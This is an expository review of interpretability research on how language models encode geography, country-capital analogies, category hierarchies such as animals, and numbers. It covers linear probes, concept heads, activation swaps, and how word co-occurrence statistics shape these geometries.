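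Location could give countries a geometry of their own. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of 39,585 places around the world to show that linear probes could find latitude and longitude in the Llama-2 models. Across the three sizes of model, the probes accounted for 88–91% of the variation in the coordinates, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

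Gurnee and Tegmark themselves noted that this didn't require a map. Suppose the model has one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on for each country. A probe can then multiply the France feature by 46 and the Japan feature by 36, and add the results to get a fairly accurate latitude for every place in either country. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels.

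To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the training data. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. They regarded this as weak evidence that the model encodes real coordinates, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

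Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared these probes with ones fitted to static word vectors, which are based on the words that appear near each word in text and involve no computation by a language model. The static vectors accounted for 50–59% of the variation in coordinates. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Neither kind of vector was good at ordering places within a country. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places that share a name, did as well as the language model Pythia-2.8B.

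Even if a probe can read accurate coordinates from a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses them. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues edited the activations of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, so that a probe would place a city closer to its true location or further away. Moving the city closer made the models better at naming its country, and moving it away made them worse. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the harm was much larger than the benefit. One possible reason is that pushing an activation in the wrong direction can damage many kinds of information at once.

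The test question is a bigger problem. The researchers asked for the city's country, but that answer should also change if the probe had found country features instead of coordinates. A question about the distance between two cities in the same country would separate the two possibilities better. Chen and colleagues also compared the distances between countries' activations with the real distances between the countries, and the average rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

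Models encode roughly where places are, but much of this information may come from which country each place is in. There is little reason to think a country swap works by moving an activation across an internal map.

### Athens − Greece + China

If Athens differs from Greece in the same way Beijing differs from China, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. Older word vectors often had this property. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested whether it holds inside Llama-2-7B. With unmodified activations, the result was closest to the right word 47% of the time.

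They suspected that other information about the words was distorting the sum. An activation for "Athens" reflects the word's meaning, but also its spelling, its first letter and perhaps its sound. An invented example with three coordinates shows how this could happen. The first coordinate stands for the nation, the second is 1 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the third is the position of the word's first letter in the alphabet.

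| Word | Nation | Capital or country | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 3 | 1 | −3 |

The first two coordinates of the result match Beijing's exactly, but the third is off by 5. Athens is 4.5 away from the result, so it is the nearest word. If we drop the third coordinate, the nearest word is Beijing.

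To separate meaning from spelling in the real model, the researchers used attention heads that copy earlier words. Some of these, called token heads, copy the next token exactly, and others, called concept heads, copy the meaning of a whole word. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) explains how to tell them apart with a word like "cardinals", which Llama splits into "card" and "inals". The researchers copied one head's output from a prompt where the model was about to repeat this word into an unrelated prompt. If "card" became more likely as the next token, the head was a token head. If "inals" became more likely one token later, the head was a concept head, because it must have carried information about the whole word.

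Each head applies two matrices to an activation before adding the result to the residual stream. V extracts some of the information, and O determines how the head writes it back. Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up the products of these matrices for the top 80 concept heads:

L = Σ O V

They ran each word through the model after the phrase "She travelled to" and multiplied the activation at the word's last token by L. The analogies between countries and capitals then came out right 80% of the time, about as often as the model gave the right capital when prompted with five examples.

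For analogies about word forms, such as code − coding + dancing = dance, the token heads worked better, raising accuracy from about 30% to about 80%, according to a summary by Feucht and colleagues. Each set of heads helped with a different kind of task, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from just any transformation of the activations. A sum over all the model's heads also did worse than the concept heads on capitals.

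"Subspace" is a slightly misleading word for what L selects, because the matrix uses all 4,096 dimensions and doesn't remove anything completely. Keeping only its 256 strongest directions left accuracy about the same, so the useful information seems to fit in a much smaller space. But restricting L to fewer directions didn't improve the results, which it might have done if the discarded directions held only irrelevant information.

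Analogies between countries and currencies were much less accurate without an introductory phrase, possibly because a word such as "real" doesn't look like a currency on its own. The test was also easier than producing "Beijing" from the whole vocabulary, because it only involved finding the nearest word in a fixed list.

The analogy results alone don't show that the model does this arithmetic. There is some evidence that the model uses the concept heads to carry meaning. When researchers copied the outputs of the 80 concept heads from one translation prompt into another, the model translated the copied concept into the new prompt's language almost 40% of the time. Feucht and colleagues also cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which some late layers produced a vector that turned Poland into Warsaw when added to it. They speculate that this vector is the same as Athens − Greece.

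Adding a fixed vector can't be the full explanation, however. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced their linear map with a shift, o ≈ s + b, the shift matched the models' answers much less often. They used unmodified activations, so part of the difference may come from irrelevant information that L filters out.

### Does the swap change the country or a general "Frenchness"?

In a look-up design, one swap can redirect many facts because the model looks them all up from the same country vector. Some neurons might respond to the China vector together with a request for a capital, and raise the score of "Beijing". Others might respond to the same vector together with a request for a language, and raise the score of "Mandarin". They would respond the same way whether the vector came from the prompt or from an edit. The swap covered every token position, so it also reached copies of the country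 that attention had already moved to the end of the prompt.

The analogy results suggest a rival explanation that needs no look-up. France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness" direction, which gives France when combined with a direction for countries and Paris when combined with one for capitals. Write F for Frenchness and C for the Chinese equivalent:

France = F + country, Paris = F + capital

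China = C + country, Beijing = C + capital

Subtracting gives

China − France = C − F = Beijing − Paris

A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors. If these equations held exactly, swapping France for China would move the activation in the same direction as swapping Paris for Beijing. The country swap would then put the answer directly into the activation, and the model would only have to detect that the answer should be a capital.

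The main evidence against this comes from the two-hop experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Swapping the unstated concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model still had to look the answer up. If the two swaps were the same edit, they would have taken effect in the same layers.

This is good evidence that Frenchness isn't the full explanation. However, the difference is a median over successful trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that weren't limited to countries, and the prompts in the main experiment included the country's name. Given Nanda's mixed results on Qwen, Frenchness could still be the right explanation for particular facts.

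Continents are another problem for the simple version. If Europe were F + continent, it would also be G + continent, where G is the German equivalent of F. F and G would then be identical, and so would the vectors for France and Germany. Feucht, Wallace and Bau also note that analogies may not work when many items share an answer. The Frenchness account could still hold if the France vector contains a European part as well as a French one, and a swap with China replaces both. That would also explain why a France-to-China edit changed one Gemma model's answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, but it wouldn't explain the difference in depth.

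Anthropic's researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks a model can do without the J-space, which further complicates the look-up account. Naming the capital of France seems to be such a task, yet a swap within the J-space changes the answer. Both results can be true if the rest of the activation also identifies France. Removing the France vector would then leave enough information to answer, while adding a strong China vector could override that information. In that case, the swap shows that later layers respond to a country's J-lens vector, but not that they normally depend on it.

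### Are countries an unusually easy case?

The J-lens has one vector per token, which suits countries such as France and China because their short, common names are single tokens. But "five" is also a single token, and its swaps failed. A single-token name may therefore be necessary for a J-lens swap, but it isn't enough.

A country's name usually refers to one thing, which may matter more. Rohweder and colleagues built a version of the J-lens for particular kinds of subject and found that it often picked up the wrong person or thing. For the actor Barry Sobel, its top words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled tools. Few country names have another meaning this strong, although Turkey and Georgia do.

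Facts about countries also tend to have distinctive answers, such as "Beijing" and "Asia". Anthropic's test looked only at the most likely next token, and these answers are easy to recognise from that. But when asked where people had studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a swap between two of those 54 could change the fact without changing the first token.

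How common the names are may matter less than one would expect. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found almost no link between how often the subjects appeared in OLMo's training text and how well the linear formula worked (a correlation of 0.14). The formula's performance correlated more strongly with how often the answers appeared (0.57) and how often subject and answer appeared in the same document (0.46). France may therefore be a good case partly because so many documents that mention it also mention Paris. These figures are for the linear formula, and nobody has made the same comparison for swaps.

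Even for countries, some facts are much easier to find in the vector than others. The researchers' version of the J-lens placed the right capital among its top five words for 42% of countries, but the right currency for only 3%. In the reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models, however, the France-to-China edit changed the currency along with the capital. If currencies are just as hard to find in those models' country vectors, the edit probably didn't insert the new currency directly, and it is more likely that the models looked it up from the new country.

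## How are animals and other members of a category encoded?

Animals have no natural order, as months and numbers do, but they belong to nested categories. A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. According to one theory, language models encode each member of a category as a corner of a geometric shape, and the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". Tests found that the words in a category share a common component, which supports part of this theory. The corners are much weaker evidence, since random groups of words produce them too. The theory also doesn't explain why swaps rarely worked on animals named in the prompt, while one worked on an animal that the prompt only implied.

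### A vector for "animal"

Pairs such as king and queen give researchers a direction for sex, but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore define the animal vector by its effect on the output. Adding it to the final vector must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. By the softmax formula, adding a vector a changes the log odds of "dog" over "cat" by

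a · ( γ(dog) − γ(cat) )

This has to be zero, so in the ideal case every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must have the same dot product with a. All other words must share a lower value, which we can make zero by choosing a suitable origin.

The gap between the two values also gives the vector a natural length. Subtraction only makes sense between vectors with definite lengths, so this lets researchers subtract the "animal" vector from the "bird" vector and find the direction of the difference.

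### When are two concepts at right angles?

The angle between two vectors depends on the coordinates. One could stretch the unembedding rows along some direction and shrink the final vectors to compensate, and the model would make exactly the same predictions, but the angles between its rows would change. To settle on one set of angles, Park and colleagues use a causal inner product. This is a replacement for the dot product that puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as a person's sex and the language of a text can. They estimate it from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows:

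⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

Suppose, as an invented example, that a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional rows: "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1). Their ordinary dot product is 1, and the angle between them is 45°. For these four rows,

Σ = [ 0.5 0.25 ; 0.25 0.25 ] and Σ⁻¹ = [ 4 −4 ; −4 8 ]

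with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix. The causal inner product of the two steps is 4 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 0, so they are now at right angles, and the slanted parallelogram formed by the four words has become a square. Researchers can get the same result by rescaling all the rows until they spread equally in every direction, which is called whitening, and then measuring angles in the usual way.

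With this inner product, Park and colleagues proved that the step from a category to a subcategory is perpendicular to the category's own vector. The step from "animal" to "bird" controls the odds of birds against other animals. By definition, adding the "animal" vector doesn't change those odds, so the step can't have any component along that vector. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" could be (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is then (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both contain the "animal" vector.

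They also proved that the members of a natural category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes that the model can make any one member more likely without changing the relative odds of the others. If "bird", "fish" and "mammal" lay on a single line, moving along it could not raise the odds of one without changing the relative odds of the other two. The three must therefore form a triangle, though its sides need not be equal.

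### Testing the theory on WordNet

To test this on real models, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. They fitted a vector to 70% of the words in each category, then measured how far the other 30% extended along it. The theory predicts that this measurement will be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words.

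For most categories, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0. The held-out scores are their most convincing result, because a fitting procedure can't create a common component in words it hasn't used.

A category's vector was also nearly at right angles to the step to its subcategory (cosine similarity close to zero), but only under the causal inner product. The results on Llama-3-8B were similar.

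The researchers then calculated how adding a vector would change the odds between words. The table shows the average change in log odds.

| Vector added | Change for that contrast | Contrast that should not change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

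Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile could easily change by a factor of three. This test is also weaker than the one with held-out words, because it used the same words to estimate the vectors and to measure the changes.

All of these tests used the unembedding matrix, whereas Anthropic's researchers made their swaps in the middle of the model. Whitening the unembedding gives suitable angles only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues regard the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the work on hierarchies to those layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players. The WordNet tests also provide little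 evidence about individual animals. Each category had at least 50 words, so the tests covered groups such as birds and carnivores but not spiders or ants.

### Would made-up categories give the same shapes?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and simplices would appear for almost any categories. It repeats the analysis with categories of random, unrelated words and finds similar plots. It also finds simplices of animals in an untrained unembedding matrix.

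One reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Whitening also pushes the words' vectors towards being perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the vectors perpendicular, and then any consistent scheme of categories would show the predicted right angles.

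The critique illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If each token's vector has length one, the rule for lengths makes the blegg vector the average of its three members:

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the meaningless hierarchy passes the test. (The critique adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2 for this pair, but the average restores its conclusion.)

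In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and described several new ones. One replaced each category's real parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. This is because when a child vector c and a parent vector p are perpendicular and equally long, c − p contains −p, so it is not perpendicular to p. The cosine similarity between c − p and p is about −0.71. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so high dimensions alone would make the hierarchy test fail.

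The bleggs pass for a different reason. The lant is one of the tokens in the blegg average. Park and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma. Even after they shuffled the rows, the right angles remained as long as the parent's words included all of the child's. They then sampled 70% of each category's words separately, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine similarity moved to about −0.2 with shuffled rows but stayed near zero with the real ones.

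Random vectors should give about that value. If a child has half as many words as its parent and each category's vector is roughly the average of its sampled words, the cosine similarity should be −0.3/√1.6, or −0.24. The real vectors don't show this shift because the animal words share a component, so almost any large sample of them gives nearly the same average. The split-sample test is therefore good evidence for shared components, but it doesn't show that the model needs exact right angles.

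Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated this test on Gemma's vectors and on vectors calculated from an idealised model of how often words occur together. Both sets came close to right angles, but neither did when the parents were shuffled. The idealised vectors also missed exact right angles, so a model could have this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

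The critique is more convincing for simplices. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, so almost any small group of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex. The theory also makes a stricter prediction, that the words in each category should cluster at that category's corner of the simplex, but Park acknowledged in the reply that they are somewhat scattered.

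The two sides also disagreed about emotions. The critique reports that words for joy had almost no component along the vector for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied that the plot didn't include a vector for joy. Park found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between joy and sadness using the critique's word lists. A positive value makes sense if both vectors contain a component for emotion, and any opposition should appear only after subtracting that component.

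One way around the problem is to study which vectors are not perpendicular. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this for eight European languages in three models in *When Language Representations Interact*. They acknowledge that whitening alone can make most pairs nearly perpendicular, but they found that the exceptions followed known similarities between languages. The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a general Germanic direction, and more closely related languages were nearer to each other. A real category can therefore form a simplex with sides of different lengths.

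### Do the relations survive a change of context?

The animal vector in these tests comes from a fixed table, but a model's activation for "dog" also depends on the sentence. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context changes the activations for about 1,000 words in 23 models. They used a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word, and prompts about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes and general knowledge about it. They then subtracted the neutral prompt's activation from the activation for each of the other prompts.

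Context moved the words in partly similar directions. A typical movement was 38–50° from the average direction, as calculated from the published variances. The movements also differed from each other in many ways, and the main direction of variation accounted for only 7–15% of these differences. If context had moved every word by the same vector, the relations between words would have stayed exactly the same.

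The movements also followed a pattern that different models share. Hu and colleagues used similarities in how words moved in one model to predict how other words would move in a second model, and the predictions were significantly better than chance. They conclude that relations among concepts stay consistent while context moves each concept in its own way. A more direct test than comparing models would be to check whether "dog" stays equally close to "cat" within one model as the context changes.

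Words for concrete things moved in more consistent directions than words for abstract ones, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average. Animals are concrete, so a single vector should capture them at least as well as most concepts. Changes of context are therefore less likely to be the main reason animal swaps failed, though the correlations are modest and the researchers didn't analyse animals separately.

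### Do the positions match human judgments?

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared activations with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. The researchers made a vector for each of 360 words and, for each of 32 scales, averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad. They used middle layers of two Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters.

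The words' positions along these vectors correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The vectors for two scales also pointed in similar directions when people associated the two qualities, for example if they tended to rate beautiful things as soft. Three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the scale vectors in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if all 32 had been perpendicular and equally long. This is good evidence that models arrange words in ways people would recognise, although it concerns positions on chosen scales rather than overall distances between animals.

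The overlaps affected the models' answers. The researchers pushed a word's activation along one scale, only at that word's positions, and asked the model to rate the word on another scale. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would make the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect was larger when the two scale vectors were more similar.

Park and colleagues' definition requires a vector for beauty to have no side effects on independent concepts. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Kozlowski and Boutyline used ordinary angles in middle layers, and beauty and softness may not be independent in the text that models learn from. Their result means that an edit along one vector can change several properties of a word at once, which could help with swaps that replace a whole animal.

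### Halfway between two corners

If a model encodes the members of a category as separate corners, it should make little use of the points between them. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this by blending the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", gradually changing the proportions from entirely one country to entirely the other. The test used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

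In Claude's early layers, the activation for a mixture of two countries followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. This resembles the separate weekday states in Llama. The researchers measured the activation's position along the line between the two unmixed activations, without relying on the J-lens.

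If animals behave the same way, an incomplete swap could leave the original animal in place, as it might for months. However, the blending experiment tested only countries, and it changed the input, whereas a swap changes the middle layers directly.

### Animals in the prompt and animals the model infers

On a regular simplex, all corners are equally far apart, so every swap between two animals would need a step of the same length. The swaps should then be equally easy or equally difficult. They work only if the J-lens vectors point to the right corners and the model still uses the edited activation. Overlap between the vectors doesn't seem to explain why swaps worked less well for animals than for countries, because in Ouro the animal vectors overlapped only slightly more than the country vectors.

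The contrast between named animals and the inferred spider is therefore more likely to come from the experiments' other differences.

| | Named animals | Spider to ant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 12 pairs with four questions each | One example, from a kind of prompt also tested on other subjects |
| Animal visible in the J-lens beforehand | Not required | Required |
| Source of the animal | A word in the prompt | A clue about webs |
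| When the model can look up facts | From the first layers | After it has identified the animal |
| Fact needed | Varied | Number of legs |

The following explanations are reasoning from these differences, since no experiment has compared the same animals and the same questions in both forms.

Selection probably explains some of the contrast, because only the spider had to appear in the J-lens before the swap. The test was also small, and one successful example wouldn't be surprising even if only a third of swaps on inferred animals worked. The success rate on two-hop prompts covers other subjects as well as animals, so it doesn't show how often animal swaps work.

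A named animal may also be harder to swap than an inferred one because later layers could recover it after the swap. Its name stays in the prompt, and most of the word's activation lies outside the J-space. Wang and Reid's results on Ouro offer some support for this, because editing more of the model's loops helped their animal swaps much more than their country swaps. For inferred concepts on Claude, by contrast, the part outside the J-space had little effect once the researchers stopped it from writing the concept back in. A model could also infer the spider again from the clue about webs, but that would take more steps than reading its name.

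Timing could also matter, because Claude might retrieve facts about a named animal before the layers where the J-lens works well, and the swap would then come too late. With the spider, Claude first has to work out which animal the clue describes, which could delay the look-up. But the countries in the main experiment were also named, and their swaps usually worked, so this explanation requires Claude to look up facts about animals earlier than facts about countries, which the published results don't show.

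The spider question may also have been unusually easy to redirect. All insects have six legs, so the edit only had to move the activation from "spider" to somewhere among the insects, not exactly to "ant". A question about a fact specific to ants would need a more precise edit.

The hierarchy theory suggests that an animal swap could also have little effect if a prompt about a named animal leaves Claude with a strong general "animal" component and only a weak one for the species. For example, assume that the vectors for "spider" and "ant" consist of the same animal component plus separate parts of equal length, with all three components at right angles to one another. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.39, the average for animals in Ouro, an activation that contains only "animal" has a loading of √0.39, or 0.62, on "spider". But its coordinates on "spider" and "ant" are equal,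 so exchanging them changes nothing. Detecting this problem requires checking the difference between the two coordinates, because the loading alone would not reveal it.

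## Where does the geometry come from?

The leading explanation is that the shapes reflect statistics of the training text. Neighbouring months appear near each other more often than distant ones, and so do closely related animals. A model that compresses these patterns into vectors can end up with circles, curves and trees, even if nothing in its training rewards those shapes. This explanation works well for months and years, but less well for animals in a model's middle layers. For numbers, the architecture, the tokenizer and the task also matter.

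### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out the mathematics for months, years and places in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They started with static word vectors, such as those from word2vec, which depend only on which words occur near each other.

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. If the words have nothing to do with each other, P_ij should be about P_i P_j. The researchers score the difference as

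M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The score is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for pairs that occur together three times as often.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec training approximately fits word vectors so that their dot products match these scores. The vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can capture only the strongest patterns in the table M. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns each word a value, and multiplying these values by M only rescales them all by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's value in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

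### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose, as an invented example, that the names of the four seasons have these scores:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The score depends only on how far apart two seasons are, so each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A table like this is a circulant matrix, and its eigenvectors are always waves:

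| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.4 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying it by the winter row, which gives 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, or 0.8 times winter's entry of 1.

The second and third patterns are a cosine and a sine, sampled every quarter turn. If we scale each to length one and multiply it by √0.8, winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The first pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so a model with room for three patterns places them on a circle.

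A fourth dimension would raise winter and summer by 0.32 and lower spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. In the month vectors, the same saddle comes from a weaker wave that completes two cycles a year.

Symmetry alone guarantees waves, but not a circle. If opposite seasons scored 0.4 and neighbouring ones 0.2, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.0, and the sine and cosine only 0.6. A model with room for two patterns would then put winter and summer at one point and spring and autumn at another. A circle comes first only if the scores also fall steadily with distance, so that the slowest wave is the strongest.

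### The months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Both conditions hold for months in English Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of text. The scores for pairs of months depended mainly on how far apart the months were in the year, and fell roughly exponentially as that gap grew. The word vectors formed the predicted circle, as did the activations of Gemma 2 2B after prompts such as "The month of the year is April". When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

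"May" is the one month out of place in the word vectors, because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the axes of the plot. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place when the prompt was only the name of a month. With the longer prompt, "May" moved towards its proper position over successive layers, so the model's processing can correct errors that come from the raw counts.

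The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. One reason is that the real table has many negative eigenvalues, which dot products within a single set of vectors can't reproduce. The evidence that the theory matches Gemma also comes mostly from comparing plots.

The researchers also removed the evidence that seems most important by setting the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the deleted scores. This test used vectors of 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

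The months keep their order when the month pairs are deleted from the table because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs with "December" more often than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so months that often occur with the same seasonal words get similar vectors. The deletion changes only 144 entries, while the seasonal pattern runs through a large part of the vocabulary. In a smaller test, the 12 months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order, because number words aren't seasonal.

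The circle therefore comes from how the months are used with many other words, and a model could learn it from text that rarely mentions two months together.

### Lines, maps and trees

The same calculation gives other shapes when the scores follow a different pattern. In the table below, A, B, C and D are words, and the numbers are invented. The last column leaves out the strongest pattern, in which all the words have equal or nearly equal values.

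| Arrangement | Scores of A with A, B, C, D | Next strongest patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Line | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | (2, 1, −1, −2), then (1, −0.78, −0.78, 1) |
| Tree with branches AB and CD | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | (1, 1, −1, −1), then (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) |

On the line, the first of these patterns puts the words in order and the second separates the middle from the ends. Together they place A at (0.63, 0.41), B at (0.32, −0.32), C at (−0.32, −0.32) and D at (−0.63, 0.41). These points form a horseshoe, which is open because A and D rarely occur together.

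Karkada and colleagues found such curves for the years from 1700 to 2020, both in word vectors and in Gemma. The word-vector curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the scores there no longer depend only on the interval. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, even though these years are a century apart, because its tokenizer splits years into digits. The theory does not account for this effect.

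Places work the same way in two dimensions. If the score for two American states depends on the distance between them, the strongest patterns should vary slowly across the map, for example from east to west. This was roughly true of word vectors. It was also roughly true of Gemma, after the researchers set aside a pattern that mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. A linear probe can add up a few of these slowly varying patterns to approximate latitude or longitude, which helps explain why probes can find coordinates even in static word vectors.

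They tested states but not countries. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China may have a related source. Earlier work showed that these analogies can arise when discrete attributes, such as being royal or female, independently affect which words occur together. Being a capital and being Chinese could be two such attributes.

For animals, the relevant distance is the number of steps between two words in a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart counted steps in WordNet and found that scores in Wikipedia fall roughly exponentially with each step. The tree row of the table shows the resulting patterns. If A and B are "flower" and "tree" and C and D are "bird" and "fish", the first pattern separates plants from animals, and the weaker ones separate flower from tree and bird from fish. A model with limited capacity would learn the broad division but not the finer ones.

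The four words in this example also form a tetrahedron, with edges of length 1.10 within a pair and 1.34 between pairs. So word counts also produce the corners that the simplex account describes, with related words closer together.

To test this more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of 21 broad categories. They compared the main patterns in the words' vectors with the predicted ones, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the vectors among the words. The real vectors matched the predictions much better than the shuffled ones, both in word2vec and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than for shuffled vectors.

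Researchers make J-lens swaps in those middle layers, so for animals the theory is weakest where it is most needed to explain the swap results. The test may understate the match, since the prompt was only a single word or name and the researchers didn't search for the best layer.

### Why different models share a code for the last digit

Numbers also form a line, but how often people use each number matters as well as the interval between numbers. People use some numbers, presumably including round ones, much more than others, which would account for the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a plain count of how often each number appears. Fu and colleagues also found these peaks in older word vectors such as GloVe, but a peak doesn't guarantee a code that a probe can read.

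To find out what produces a readable code, they trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on ten billion tokens of web text, altering the text or the model's access to it. The table shows how well a probe could read the last digit from a number's embedding, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
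| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context cut to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same frequencies | Chance |

The peaks were almost identical in every condition, including the last, so the frequency of each number is enough to produce them. The readable code depends on context. Some of it comes from the words around a number, since the model learned part of the code even when it never saw two numbers together. Much of the rest comes from seeing numbers near other numbers.

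These results support the idea that text statistics shape the code, but also show that counts of word pairs aren't enough to explain it. Word2vec reached only 29 on the same text. The transformer reached 45 even when its input contained only one number at a time, so it must extract more from the context than word2vec does.

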